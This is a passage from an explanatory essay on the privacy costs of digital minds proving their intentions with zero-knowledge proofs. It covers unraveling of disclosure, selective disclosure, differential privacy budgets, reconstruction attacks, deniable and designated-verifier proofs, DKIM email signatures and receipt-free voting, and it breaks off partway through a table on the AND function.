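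One of Peppet's students faced the same problem in job interviews. A fellow candidate was telling employers, unprompted, that she did not want children in the next five years, and the student felt she had to say something similar or employers would suspect her of planning a family.

Vera's plan to leave her employer is just as private. Suppose the company employs a hundred digital minds, twenty of which plan to leave within a year, and it gives the best training to those it expects to stay. The eighty that plan to stay then have a reason to prove it.

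| Stayers who prove it | Minds still silent | Chance that a silent mind plans to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 72 | 28 | 71% |
| 80 | 20 | 100% |

The zero-knowledge proofs work perfectly here, but Vera's employer still learns about her from her colleagues' proofs, even though she hasn't used one herself. Peppet's student could at least have lied, which a sound proof system prevents Vera from doing. The more credible the system makes her promise to the partner, the more her employer can learn from her refusal to make another one. The eight stayers who are still silent in the third row, perhaps because they object to the practice on principle, suffer as well.

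Peppet takes the idea from the judge Richard Posner, who suggested that unraveling might make legal protection of privacy futile. Peppet thinks the law can slow unraveling, but he acknowledges the case against doing so. A dangerous driver who hides her record makes safer drivers pay for her accidents, and Vera's employer would be spending its training budget on people about to leave. The strength of this objection depends on what is being hidden. Hiding an intention to copy designs directly harms the partner, whereas most people think a worker may keep an intention to change jobs to herself.

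### True proofs that mislead

If a prover can choose which proofs to show, even true ones can mislead. In an earlier example, every honest mind and one copier in twenty passed an examination, so a mind that passed was 83 per cent likely to be honest. Suppose copiers can sit twenty such examinations in private, with independent results, and show only a pass. Each copier then has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once. Of a hundred minds, the twenty honest ones and about 51 of the eighty copiers will present a pass, so a mind that presents one is only 28 per cent likely to be honest. The partner requires a probability of at least one third, so it will refuse every mind that presents a pass.

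Honest minds are therefore worse off because copiers hide their failures. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies this problem with a sender who runs one public test and may then run others in private, and a receiver who expects some results to stay hidden. In one example, the receiver's response is worth 0 to the sender if the probability of good news is below one third, 2 if it is between one third and two thirds, and 3 if it is above two thirds.

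Suppose a public test leaves the partner 50 per cent sure that a digital mind is honest, so its builder can expect 2. Half of all builders also have a conclusive private test, and they reveal the result only if the mind passes. Of 100 minds, 50 are honest, and 25 of those will have a second pass to show. The other 25 honest minds and all 50 dishonest ones will show nothing more, so the partner's estimate for a mind without a second pass falls to one third. If more than half of builders had the private test, the estimate would fall below one third, and a builder with an honest mind but no private test would get nothing.

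Dai and colleagues show that the problem disappears if everyone knows how many private tests the sender can run. A sender who can run three, for example, can publish three results to show that it has hidden nothing, using uninformative tests to make up the number if necessary. But a digital mind's builder can copy it and test the copies as often as its resources allow, so nobody outside will know the limit. This is another reason for the partner to choose the test after the builder has fixed the mind's state.

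A true statement about one's plans can also steer the listener. In the game described earlier, Artemov and Prud'homme showed how B, by truthfully revealing one future move, could lead a cautious player A into getting 2 instead of 3. B misled A by revealing its plan for the left branch but not the right. If A had known both plans, A would have gone right and received 3.

Vera could do the same by proving exactly how well she will work if the partner shares only its sketches, and proving nothing about what she will do with the full designs. A cautious partner might then share only the sketches, even if sharing everything would be better for it. The partner should therefore ask for matching proofs about both options. This is easy with two options but not in a long game. In the earlier game with ten decisions each, B needed at most ten disclosures, but A would need almost 700,000 answers to know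 what B would do at every point.

### Relieving the pressure to prove

The simplest remedy is to ban the question. American rules forbid employers to ask applicants about disabilities or marital status. Peppet cites the economist Robert Frank, who argues that such bans rarely stop unraveling because applicants with the favored answer will volunteer it. If the law forbade Vera's employer to ask about plans to leave, the eighty who plan to stay would still have the same reason to prove it.

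A ban on disclosure would be stronger. American banks may not publicize the results of official examinations, because customers would rush from banks that stayed silent to those with good reports. Peppet thinks that extending such a ban to individuals would, in many cases, be an unconstitutional restriction on speech in the United States. People also find substitutes for the missing information. Colleges that promise to ignore applicants' finances can favor those who apply early under a binding agreement, because students who need aid are less likely to apply that way. Similarly, a mind forbidden to prove its loyalty might prove that it had paid for five years of computing near the office, which would suggest that it planned to stay.

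Peppet considers bans on using the information the most promising remedy for unraveling. Since 2008, American law has forbidden health insurers to base their contracts on genetic test results, so a healthy customer gains nothing by volunteering hers. Courts use a similar rule when they tell juries to ignore a defendant's silence. If Vera's employer could not consider plans to leave when allocating training, employees who planned to stay would gain nothing by proving it, and most would presumably stop doing so.

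It is hard to tell whether an employer has obeyed such a rule, since a manager can always give another reason for a decision. An employer that allocated training by computer could use the hidden-rule scheme of Canetti and colleagues to prove that its formula did not use the forbidden fact. But the formula might still use another fact that happened to identify the leavers. Such a rule would also face political resistance, because people with the most favorable information are often affluent and influential, and they would lose the advantage of disclosing it.

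A coarse predicate could give the employer part of what it wants. Vera might prove "I will give at least two months' notice before leaving", which would let the company plan for her departure. Stayers and many leavers could both prove this, so it would reveal little about who planned to leave. It would work best if the employer had only one decision to make, such as whether to give a mind access to a long project. If the employer could raise pay in small steps, stayers would gain by proving the narrower statement, and proving only the coarse one would soon look suspicious.

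Coarse information can help or hinder cooperation. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, gave ten language models different amounts of information about one another in trading, bargaining and auctions. In the auctions, replacing a ranking of buyers and sellers with their exact values and costs cut the gains from trade for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from about 95 to 64 per cent of the maximum. The agents demanded better prices and missed profitable deals. But in the trading game, replacing rankings with exact values raised the gains for Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, from 72 to 86 per cent. The researchers decided what each agent knew, so these results bear on how much a predicate should reveal, but not on whether disclosure would unravel on its own.

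The most drastic remedy is to make some proofs impossible. Peppet describes a proposal by James Miller and Lixin Gao for presidents to keep encrypted diaries that even they could not open during their lifetimes, so a president who failed to produce the diary would arouse no suspicion. Similarly, a digital mind could need a second key for every proof. The custodian of that key would approve statements about protecting a partner's designs but none about changing jobs. The custodian would also have to control sealed inspections, because otherwise a mind that intended to stay in its job could invite an inspector to report on its loyalty.

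Timing and the number of people taking part would matter as much as the cryptography. If Vera gave up her ability to prove her plans the week before a loyalty review, her employer could treat that decision as it would have treated her silence. She would have to give it up before she had anything to hide, and most of her colleagues would have to do the same. In Dye's model, even if half of all minds are known to be unable to prove anything, the others do better by staying silent only if they fall below 0.41.

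## What many narrow proofs reveal together

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that its statement is true. But Vera will make many promises over her career, and the information these statements reveal accumulates even if every proof is perfect. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, considers this kind of accumulation the greatest risk to privacy, because someone can combine pieces of information that each seem innocuous.

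### Measuring a proof in bits

A verifier learns more from a fact that was less likely beforehand. If a share *p* of minds satisfies a predicate, learning that Vera satisfies it gives log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. Each bit halves the number of minds she could be. The digital rights group EFF uses this formula to calculate that knowing someone's birthday gives 8.51 bits and that about 33 bits are enough to identify anyone on Earth.

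| Share of minds that satisfy the predicate | Bits if Vera satisfies it | Bits if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0145 | 6.64 |
| 80% | 0.32 | 2.32 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 2.32 | 0.32 |

Thirty independent predicates that each split the population in half can single out one mind in a billion, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. If 99 per cent of minds satisfied each predicate, thirty proofs would still leave about 740 million of the billion as candidates.

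Proving a predicate that nearly everyone satisfies reveals little about a person, but failing to prove it reveals a lot. Low Entropy's *Entropy and Privacy Analysis* warns against judging a system by its average, using the example of a group of 100 people split 99 to 1. The average disclosure is only 0.08 bits, but the one person in the minority loses all anonymity. A designer who minimized the average would favor this kind of question.

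The number of bits a verifier learns doesn't measure how much harm the disclosure does. If one mind in five is honest, Vera's proof that she will not copy the designs gives the partner 2.32 bits, which she wants the partner to have. Revealing her plan to leave her employer would also give 2.32 bits if one mind in five had such a plan, but she has good reason to hide it.

### Two harmless questions

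You can add up the bits of information each fact reveals only when the facts are independent. As EFF points out, someone who knows your birthday learns nothing more from your star sign. Related facts can also reveal more together than the sum of what each reveals alone.

Suppose Vera's employer runs a hundred minds in two data centers, and twenty of the minds plan to leave within a year. The other eighty will each need space in exactly one center. To plan next year's capacity, the manager of each center asks every mind that can do so to prove that it will not need space there.

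| Minds | Number | Needs no space in the north | Needs no space in the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying, in the north | 40 | False | True |
| Staying, in the south | 40 | True | False |
| Leaving | 20 | True | True |

Sixty minds can give the northern manager a proof, and twenty of them plan to leave. The same numbers apply to the southern manager. Only the twenty who plan to leave can prove both statements, so if the managers compare their lists, they will know that Vera plans to leave. Each proof alone reveals 0.74 bits, and the two together reveal 2.32 bits.

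Steinke describes a related attack, the *differencing attack*, which compares two totals. An employer that pays for health care may know how many of its staff are receiving prenatal care. If the number rises by one on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess that the new employee is pregnant. A weekly count of the minds that plan to leave could expose Vera in the same way if it rose by one in the week she joined.

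### Reconstructing a mind from totals

Vera might try to hide single facts by proving only how many statements in a group are true. Suppose she keeps secret whether each of four statements is true: she dislikes her manager, she has been ill, she is learning Portuguese, and she plans to leave. A verifier asks three questions, each about her plan to leave and a different pair of the other statements. Each time, she proves that exactly one of the three statements in the question is true.

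If she did not plan to leave, exactly one statement in every pair of the other three would have to be true. That is impossible, because the other two would both be false if she disliked her manager and both true if she didn't, yet exactly one of them must be true. So she plans to leave and the other three statements are false, which means the three totals have revealed all four secrets.

Approximate totals can be almost as revealing. Dinur and Nissim proved this in 2003 for a database made up of a string of zeros and ones. Each digit would normally belong to a different person, but the digits could also represent a hundred private facts about Vera. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof. Suppose the attacker asks how many facts are true in every possible group, and each answer is off by less than 5. The attacker then picks any list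 of a hundred guesses whose totals all differ from those answers by less than 5.

At least eighty of those guesses must be right. If more than twenty were wrong, at least eleven would be wrong in the same direction. For example, the attacker might have guessed that eleven true facts were false. The attacker has already asked how many facts in exactly that group are true, and the answer was above 6 because the true total is 11. The guesses imply a total of 0, which is too far from that answer, so the attacker would have rejected them.

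This attack needs 2¹⁰⁰ questions, which nobody could ask. But Dinur and Nissim also found a practical version, in which the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of facts. It needs more accurate answers, with errors well below the square root of the number of facts. For 10,000 facts, that is well below 100, or 1 per cent. Cohen and colleagues report that some of their group used such attacks successfully against Diffix, a family of commercial systems designed to prevent them. They quote a textbook on the principle: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

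The result has limits. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that many different databases may fit the same published answers, so an attacker cannot always recover a unique original. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) adds that the original attack on Diffix required a complete list of the clients' identification numbers. The practical attack also needs questions about sufficiently varied groups. But Vera's proofs contain no errors, so they protect her less than the theorem assumes. Even if she proved only statements such as "at least 25 of these fifty are true", a verifier could find the exact total from six such proofs.

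### Adding noise

*Differential privacy* protects individual records by adding random noise to answers computed from a database. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) gives the standard definition. For any two databases that differ in one person's record, the probability of any set of answers from one must be at most *e*^*ε* times its probability from the other, plus a small allowance *δ*. A smaller *ε* means less possible loss of privacy.

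A machine could achieve an *ε* of 0.1 for one of Vera's secrets by giving the true answer 52.5 per cent of the time and the false one 47.5 per cent of the time. If one mind in five plans to leave, a "yes" from this machine raises the chance that Vera does from 20 to about 22 per cent. A result from Kairouz and colleagues implies that, with an *ε* of 0.1 and no allowance, any verifier that errs equally often in both directions must be wrong at least 47.5 per cent of the time.

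The losses accumulate with each answer, at a rate given by *composition* rules. Under the simplest rule, they add up, so a hundred answers at 0.1 each cost 10. A better rule allows a small chance *δ* that the loss exceeds the stated total. For *k* answers, the total is then

*kε*(*e*^*ε* − 1) + *ε*√(2*k* ln(1/*δ*)).

With *δ* at one in a million, this gives 1.05 + 5.26, or about 6.3. A newer version of the rule in Steinke's chapter gives about 5.8. The lowest possible figure is smaller still. In the examples from *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), the better rule overstated the loss by 30 to 40 per cent.

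The total is usually below 10 because the random errors rarely all point the same way. The full loss would occur in Vera's case only if the machine gave the same answer a hundred times in a row. But even a loss of 6.3 could multiply the odds that she plans to leave by about 550, which would raise a 20 per cent suspicion to more than 99 per cent.

These are worst cases. A verifier that asks the machine the same question a hundred times and takes the majority answer will be right only about 69 per cent of the time, rising to about 94 per cent after a thousand answers. The machine can prevent this gain in accuracy by storing its first answer and repeating it, but a verifier can get around that by rewording the question.

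### Why noise spoils a promise

Noise makes the machine's answer less useful to Vera's partner. Under the original payoffs, with one honest mind in five, the partner should share only if a pass at least doubles the odds that Vera is honest. This requires an *ε* of at least 0.69. At that setting, the machine would give the right answer two times in three, so it would fail one honest mind in three. If betrayal left the partner with −20, a pass would have to multiply the odds by 42, which requires an *ε* of about 3.7.

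The factor that persuades the partner is therefore the same factor by which Vera loses privacy about the predicate. She should prove the predicate exactly, since she wants to reveal that it holds. An exact proof gives it no differential privacy, whatever the *ε*. Adding noise to the answers about her other secrets would not help the partner.

Noise works much better for questions about large groups. A standard way to publish a count with an *ε* of 0.1 adds an error that is typically about 14. That makes the count nearly useless to an employer with a hundred minds, twenty of whom plan to leave. If it employed 10,000 and 2,000 planned to leave, the same noise would hardly affect its planning, and Vera's plan would be just as well protected.

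Neither Vera nor her partner should choose the noise alone, because Vera could pick an error that made her look better, and a partner that knew the error could subtract it. Instead, each could contribute a random number, with Vera committing to hers cryptographically before seeing her partner's. She would then generate the noise from both numbers and prove in zero knowledge that she had done so, without revealing her own.

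### Refusals, pooled answers and copies

Vera could keep track of what she has proved and refuse any question that would reveal too much. But suppose she has already proved that she needs no space in the northern data center, and the southern manager asks her to prove the same about the southern one. If she refuses only when the true answer would expose a plan to leave, her refusal exposes the plan. She must instead refuse whenever any possible answer, true or not, would reveal too much when combined with her earlier ones. A mind that planned to stay would also refuse if it followed this rule. The rule works only as long as minds that plan to stay resist the pressure to volunteer their proofs, which is the unraveling problem again.

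Verifiers can also share what they learn. *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) lists this as one of the main weaknesses of restricting which questions can be asked, along with the work of tracking all earlier questions. If Vera lets thirty partners each ask one question that splits the population in half, each partner learns at most one bit, but together they can pick her out of a billion minds.

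Copying creates a privacy problem that humans do not have. Every copy of Vera knows the secrets she formed before she was copied, and any copy can reveal them. Suppose a thousand new copies each give one noisy answer, with an *ε* of 0.1, about the plan to leave. Each answer reveals almost nothing, but a verifier that collects them all will be right about the plan 94 per cent of the time, just as if it had asked one mind a thousand times. A copy that had refused to answer would lose its privacy too. The risk is smaller for anything that happened after the copies separated, because their memories and plans then begin to differ.

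An attacker who controls a copy can also rewind it, as in the earlier Schnorr example. Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues studied attackers who reset a prover to its initial state and make it reuse the same random numbers in *Resettable Zero-Knowledge* (1999). According to *Resettable zero-knowledge (extended abstract)* (2000), this attack trivially broke every zero-knowledge proof known at the time. Bellare et al. (2001) examined a related attack in which someone could question several instances of one prover at once, reset them at will, and then impersonate the prover.

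Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues also constructed proofs for every statement in NP that stay secure when the prover is reset, if problems such as the discrete logarithm are hard. But no proof that the prover *knows* something can stay secure under resetting, because such a proof must, by definition, allow anyone who can rewind the prover to extract the knowledge. Vera needed a proof of knowledge because her cryptographic commitment had more than one possible opening. A scheme with only one possible opening would let her use the safer proofs, but it would no longer hide her data from someone with unlimited computing power.

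Vera can rely less than the keeper of an ordinary database on disclosed information going out of date. A bank can replace a leaked card number, and a new census will cover partly different people. Vera has only one set of memories, and a fact she proves about them this year may still be true in fifty years.

### Keeping a budget

One defense is to limit the total loss of privacy and stop answering once that limit is reached. Steinke compares this *privacy budget* to money, since spending more on one answer leaves less for the others. Real systems already give users such budgets, according to *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* (2024).

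For exact proofs, Vera could set a limit in bits on how much she discloses. If a billion digital minds existed and she always wanted to be one of at least a thousand candidates, she could reveal just under 20 bits. That would allow eight independent proofs that one mind in five can give, or almost 1,400 that 99 per cent can give. For related predicates, she would have to work out what share of minds satisfied all of them together, or she would miss combinations like the two data centers.

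The balance must not reveal her answers either. If the amount deducted depended on whether she passed or failed, anyone who saw the balance could work out the result. Unless she keeps the balance secret, she must deduct the larger amount in both cases. A predicate that 99 per cent of minds satisfy would then use 6.64 bits every time, and the budget would cover three such predicates instead of almost 1,400.

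It also matters who has a privacy budget and who tracks its use. *Big Bird* (2025) examined a draft web standard for measuring the effect of advertisements, which gave each company a separate budget for each user's device and period. The privacy guarantees could fail even without collusion, for instance because companies adapted their questions to one another's results. *Big Bird* therefore proposes a single budget shared by all companies. But a hostile company could use it up on purpose, so the design also sets quotas. Without them, a competitor could use up Vera's budget with pointless questions, leaving none for her partner's.

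Vera has the best reason to guard her budget, but all her copies would have to share it, which is difficult if they are out of contact. Her employer could coordinate them, though it might gain by exceeding the budget. An outside custodian would have less reason to exceed it, but would see who was asking about her and what they wanted to know. That might reveal that she was applying for another job.

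### Menus, separate identities and expiry dates

A fixed menu of permitted questions would be easier to manage. Its designers could check every combination in advance, and would notice that the two questions about data centers should not both appear. Questions about levels on one scale are especially safe. Ten unrelated yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, but ten questions of the form "at least this much notice before leaving" have only eleven. Cohen and colleagues note that questions about thresholds also need less noise than questions about the varied groups used in reconstruction. A menu is less useful for an unusual project, because the partner may need to ask a question that nobody foresaw. Even with a safe menu, a partner who asks the same question every week can detect a change of plan.

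*Unlinkable proofs*, like those of the driving-license system described earlier, prevent verifiers from telling whether two proofs came from the same mind. If the managers of the data centers needed only a count of free places, such proofs would stop them from matching their two lists. But Vera's partner has to know that the mind that made the promise will also do the work, so Vera cannot be anonymous there. The statements being proved can also link proofs. EFF found that the short description a browser sends to every website gives about 10.5 bits of identifying information on average, enough to distinguish the browser from all but about one in 1,500 others. A digital mind that always used an unusual predicate, or an old version of the proving software, could be just as easy to track.

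Finally, answers can lose their value with age. *Continual Counting with Gradual Privacy Expiration* studies guarantees that weaken over time, on the assumption that old data is less sensitive. Vera's plan to leave will matter much less once she has left. An expiry date on a certificate cannot make a verifier forget what it learned, but that knowledge may become obsolete as Vera changes. Suppose a plan has a 5 per cent chance of reversing each month. A year after an exact proof, the chance that the plan is the same is only 64 per cent, and a fact that was worth 1 bit now gives the verifier only about 0.06 bits about her present state. She could reasonably restore most of that bit to her budget. But if the proof concerned her temperament, and the monthly chance of change were one in a thousand, it would still be right almost 99 per cent of the time after a year, and she could restore very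 little.

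## Proofs that can be passed on and proofs that cannot

A verifier can always repeat what it has learned about Vera, but whether anyone believes the verifier depends on the kind of proof she gave. A *transferable proof* convinces anyone the verifier passes it to. A *deniable proof* convinces its intended verifier, but the verifier cannot use it to convince others.

Suppose the partner offers Vera a job after the project but will hold it open only if she proves she intends to take it. She now has to prove the plan she has been hiding from her employer. If the proof is transferable, the partner can later threaten to send it to her employer unless she accepts lower pay, whereas a deniable proof would leave her employer with only the partner's word.

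### A record the partner could have made up

Schnorr's protocol proves only that Vera knows a secret number, but a proof about her plans could use the same sequence of first message, challenge and response. The partner could fake a record of the exchange by working backwards, as in the earlier example, so her employer, which did not see the exchange, should learn nothing from the record.

In practice, this depends on whether the employer thinks the partner would forge a record. Suppose the employer puts the chance that Vera plans to leave at 20 per cent, and expects the partner to show it a genuine record if she does. If the partner would be just as sure to forge one when she has no such plan, seeing a record leaves the estimate at 20 per cent. If the partner would forge one only one time in ten, seeing a record raises the estimate to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or 71 per cent. Deniability therefore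 gives Vera little protection if the partner has a reputation for honesty. It would not have helped much with the two data-center managers either, since they had no reason to lie to each other.

The partner can also cheat during the conversation by secretly forwarding Vera's first message to her employer and letting the employer choose the challenge. The employer would then know that the challenge was chosen after Vera sent that message, so her response would convince the employer too. *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications* (Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo, 1996) describes attacks with such hidden co-verifiers, who can choose the challenge jointly so that none of them controls it alone.

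### Replacing the challenge with a hash

In 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed a method that needs no back-and-forth. Vera hashes her first message, uses the result as the challenge, and sends the whole proof at once. The partner can check it at any time.

A toy hash could square the first message and keep the remainder on division by 11. Vera's first message in the earlier example was 16, and 16² = 256 leaves a remainder of 3, so her challenge is 3 and her response is again 3. These are the same three numbers as in the conversation, but now anyone can confirm that the challenge follows from the first message. The fake transcript fails this check because its first message was 4 and its challenge was 2, while 4² = 16 leaves a remainder of 5, so the challenge should have been 5.

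A forger could keep making fakes until one passed, which would take about eleven attempts with these numbers. With a real hash function and a full-sized challenge, it would take more attempts than any computer could make. The partner could therefore forward Vera's proof to her employer, who would find it just as convincing.

Such a proof can still count as zero-knowledge, and Pass explains why in *On Deniability in the Common Reference String and Random Oracle Model*. Cryptographers often analyze a hash function as if it were a table of random values, called a random oracle, and let the simulator fill in the table. In the example, the simulator could make the fake valid by setting the hash of 4 to 2, but the partner has to use the public hash function, which maps 4 to 5. Pass therefore calls a protocol deniable only if it is zero-knowledge and the verifier could run the simulator itself.

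The same problem arises in proofs that rely on a random string shared by everyone, because the simulator may choose the string, unlike the verifier. Pass proves that, with the standard kind of simulator, such a string helps very little if the proof must also be deniable. With a random oracle, deniable proofs are possible for every statement in NP, but they need at least two messages. If Vera's proof is a single message, her partner can convince others by forwarding it, unless she writes it for the partner alone.

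### A proof for one verifier

Jakobsson and colleagues show how to do that. Vera proves that "either I plan to take the job, or I know the partner's secret key". The partner knows that it has kept its key secret, so it concludes that she plans to take the job. Her employer cannot conclude this from the proof, because the partner could have used its key to produce the proof itself. The partner cannot convince the employer by revealing the key, since that would only confirm that it could have forged the proof.

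Their method uses a cryptographic commitment that the owner of a secret key can open to any number. To illustrate this with Schnorr's protocol and the same small numbers, suppose the partner's secret key is 5. Its public key is then 9, the remainder when 2⁵ = 32 is divided by 23.

1. Vera picks the number 3 and a random exponent, 4. She multiplies 2³ by 9⁴, which leaves 2 on division by 23. This 2 is her cryptographic commitment to the number 3.
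2. She picks the nonce 4, so her first message is again 16.
3. She hashes both values. This toy hash squares the first message, adds the cryptographic commitment and keeps the remainder on division by 11. Since 256 + 2 = 258, the result is 5.
4. She adds her number to the hash to get the challenge, 5 + 3 = 8.
5. She multiplies the challenge by her secret, 7, and adds the nonce. The result is 60, which leaves 5, her response. She sends the whole calculation except the nonce and her secret.

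Vera could not choose her challenge, because she had to fix her number before she knew the hash. The partner can choose its number afterwards, so it can turn the earlier fake transcript into a valid proof.

| | Vera's proof | Partner's forgery |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 16 | 4 |
| Cryptographic commitment | 2 | 2 |
| Hash | 5 | 7 |
| Number added to the hash | 3 | 6 |
| Challenge | 8 | 2 |
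| Response | 5 | 5 |

The partner opens the same cryptographic commitment as 6, using 10 as the random exponent. Both proofs pass every check, so the employer cannot tell which kind it received.

A partner that wanted to sell Vera's secret could arrange not to know its own key, for example by creating it jointly with her employer, with each keeping one part. The employer would then know that the partner could not have forged the proof alone. Jakobsson and colleagues suggest that an agency should register keys and require the partner to prove, without outside help, that it knows its key.

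One proof can also serve several verifiers. Three partners could combine their keys so that a forgery would require all three to cooperate. Each partner knows it didn't help forge the proof, so the proof convinces all of them. Outsiders still can't rule out a forgery, though they may think three partners are less likely to collude than one is to forge a proof alone.

If everyone trusts the partner never to forge a proof, a thief can use a stolen one to convince others. Jakobsson and colleagues suggest encrypting the proof so that only the partner can read it. As long as the partner doesn't decrypt it for anyone else, the thief has a file that looks like random data.

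### Deniable messages

Messages are easier to make deniable than proofs. If Vera encrypts a message with a key that only she and the partner have, the partner knows it came from her but could have encrypted the same message itself. *Concurrent Zero-Knowledge* (Dwork, Naor and Sahai, 1999) introduced the general problem of *deniable authentication*, in which the recipient is sure who sent a message but can't prove it to anyone else.

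They connected this problem to the difficulty of holding many conversations at once. A simulator often works by rewinding the verifier and trying again. If Vera's copies are talking to several verifiers, rewinding one conversation may disturb the others, so there may be no simulator to show that the verifiers could have invented the records. Dwork and colleagues designed protocols that avoid this by controlling the timing of messages. The protocols assume that the participants' clocks run at similar enough speeds, which may not hold for a digital mind because its host can slow it down or pause it.

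### Email signatures that last too long

Email users can lose deniability by accident. Many servers sign outgoing mail under a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) so that receiving servers can detect messages with forged senders. As the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Ok Google* (2020), the signature is needed only until the message arrives, but it remains in the mailbox. Anyone who later steals the message can prove to strangers that it is genuine.

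WikiLeaks used these signatures in 2016 to authenticate emails stolen from the Google account of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. In 2020, a security researcher verified an email from 2015. Google no longer used the key that had signed it, but other people had kept the public half. Until 2012, Google and several other companies used signing keys so short that an attacker could crack one in hours. When they adopted longer keys to stop forgeries, they also unintentionally made it possible to prove indefinitely that an old email was authentic.

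Senders cannot always avoid the problem by leaving their mail unsigned. ProPublica's *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC* describes an email from a lawyer whose firm did not use DKIM. When the message reached Gmail, Google added its own signature under a related standard called ARC.

Green asked Google to replace its signing keys regularly and publish the old secret ones. Anyone could then forge an old email with a valid signature, so signatures on old emails would stop being evidence. New mail would be safe because Google would already be signing it with another key. In *DKIM*, diziet (2023) released a tool that does this for people who run their own mail servers. *KeyForge*, by Specter, Park and Green, proposes signatures that become forgeable after a while.

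Releasing the key would not stop a thief who had already published the mail or used a public timestamp to prove he had it. Green accepts this but thinks the danger to archives containing years of old mail is more serious.

Provable mail can also serve the public. Bloomberg News (2025) used cryptographic analysis, among other methods, to test thousands of emails to and from the financier Jeffrey Epstein. The reporters could not confirm many older messages this way and also relied on metadata, public information and interviews, according to the account quoted in *How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails* (Roush, 2025). Green replies to such objections that people who want provable mail can sign it themselves, and that nobody asked for DKIM to do this by default.

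Stolen mail may soon prove even more, because *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026), the draft of DKIM's successor, extends signatures to the sender and recipient addresses at each step of a message's journey. The draft's sections on key management and security do not mention publishing old secret keys, and neither does the advice on replacing keys in *DKIM2 Best Practices* (Herr, 2026).

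An examiner that signs statements about digital minds could avoid this mistake by publishing each signing key soon after the statements expire. Vera's partner would have relied on the statement by then, and a thief who broke into the partner's files years later could not use it to prove anything.

### Voters who must not be able to prove their votes

People are sometimes better off if they cannot prove something, even when they want to. If a voter can prove how she voted, someone can buy her vote or threaten her into voting a certain way. Without such proof, she can take the buyer's money and vote as she likes, so the buyer has no reason to pay. Voting systems therefore aim to be *receipt-free*, meaning they give voters no evidence that would prove to others how they voted.

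A voter still wants to know that the voting center counted her vote. Jakobsson and colleagues suggest giving her a proof designated for her alone. If an armed man demands to see it, she can use her key to forge one showing that she voted as he ordered. This works only if she has some time alone with a computer, and Jakobsson and colleagues exclude attackers who control everything she does.

Digital minds could undo this protection. Even if the voting system gives Vera no receipt, she remembers how she voted, and her memory can serve as a receipt if she can prove facts about her own state. Before a union vote, an employer could also ask its workers to prove that they intend to vote against the union. Making these proofs deniable would not help, because a deniable proof still convinces its intended verifier, which in this case is the employer.

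Vera would need to be unable to produce such proofs. She could delete her memory of the vote right after casting it, but she could still prove her intention beforehand. The custodian of a second key, described earlier as a way to slow unraveling, could refuse to approve any proof about votes.

### When Vera wants a proof to travel

Some promises are more useful if everyone can check them. If Vera pledges never to copy any client's designs, she can give the same transferable proof to thousands of clients, but she would need a separate deniable proof for each client or agreed group of clients. Transferable proofs can also build her reputation, since a new client can compare what she once proved she would do with what she did. If she breaks her promise, the partner will want evidence that a court can trust, not a record that the partner could have forged.

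Vera can often separate her promise from the evidence that she intends to keep it. She could sign an ordinary contract not to copy the designs, and give the partner a deniable proof that she intends to honor it. The partner could take the contract to court, which would need to establish what she promised and what she did, but usually not what she intended when she signed.

This separation doesn't work for the job offer, because an ordinary signed acceptance would reveal her plan. She could instead use an *undeniable signature*, which nobody can verify without the signer's help. It is called undeniable because the signer can't disown a genuine signature when she takes part in the check. If she also designates the partner as the verifier, the partner can be sure that she has accepted, and she can later confirm the signature to an arbitrator without confirming it to her employer.

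### How a deniable proof can become convincing again

Deniability depends on outsiders' doubts about where a record came from. A witness whom the employer trusts could remove those doubts by watching the conversation. Without a witness, the partner could still create evidence by having a public service timestamp Vera's first message and then taking its challenge from a lottery held an hour later. The record would then show that the first message came before the challenge. A proof designated for the partner stays deniable even then, because the partner's key would let it answer any challenge the lottery produced.

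Sealed hardware is a greater threat. A trusted execution environment could hold the partner's secret key, receive Vera's proof, and sign a statement that its program never uses the key to forge proofs. Her employer would then know that the proof was genuine. Jakobsson and colleagues mention a way to register keys that would help here, in which the partner hands its secret key to the agency. A partner whose key could not leave the machine would be unable to do this, though Vera would have to trust the agency not to misuse the keys it received. The hardware attacks described earlier would also help her, because a partner that could have extracted the machine's signing key could have forged the statement, just as anyone could forge old email once the key that signed it was published.

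A partner that is also a digital mind may not need any of this equipment. It could prove to Vera's employer that it remembers receiving the proof from her and did not forge it. The methods that let her prove her intentions would also let others prove what she had told them. To prevent this, the partner could check her proof inside a sealed machine that reports only whether to hold the post open and then erases the proof. But the partner would still remember the answer and could prove that too, unless it agreed to forget why it had kept the post open.

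## Revealing an intention only when it is shared

A deniable proof would stop the partner from convincing anyone else that Vera plans to leave her employer, but the partner would still know. If the partner had no job for her, she would have revealed her secret for nothing. The partner may be just as reluctant to speak first, because it doesn't want her employer to hear that it hires away other companies' workers. Both would gain from a procedure that lets them learn whether they are both interested, without letting an uninterested party learn anything about the other.

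### What each side learns

Suppose each party answers yes or no in secret, and the procedure announces "yes" only if both answers are yes. This rule is the *AND function*.

| Vera's answer | Partner's answer | Result | What Vera learns | What the partner learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| No | Yes | No | Nothing | Vera said no |
| Yes | No | No | The partner said no | Nothing |
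| Yes | Yes | Yes | The partner said yes | Vera said yes |

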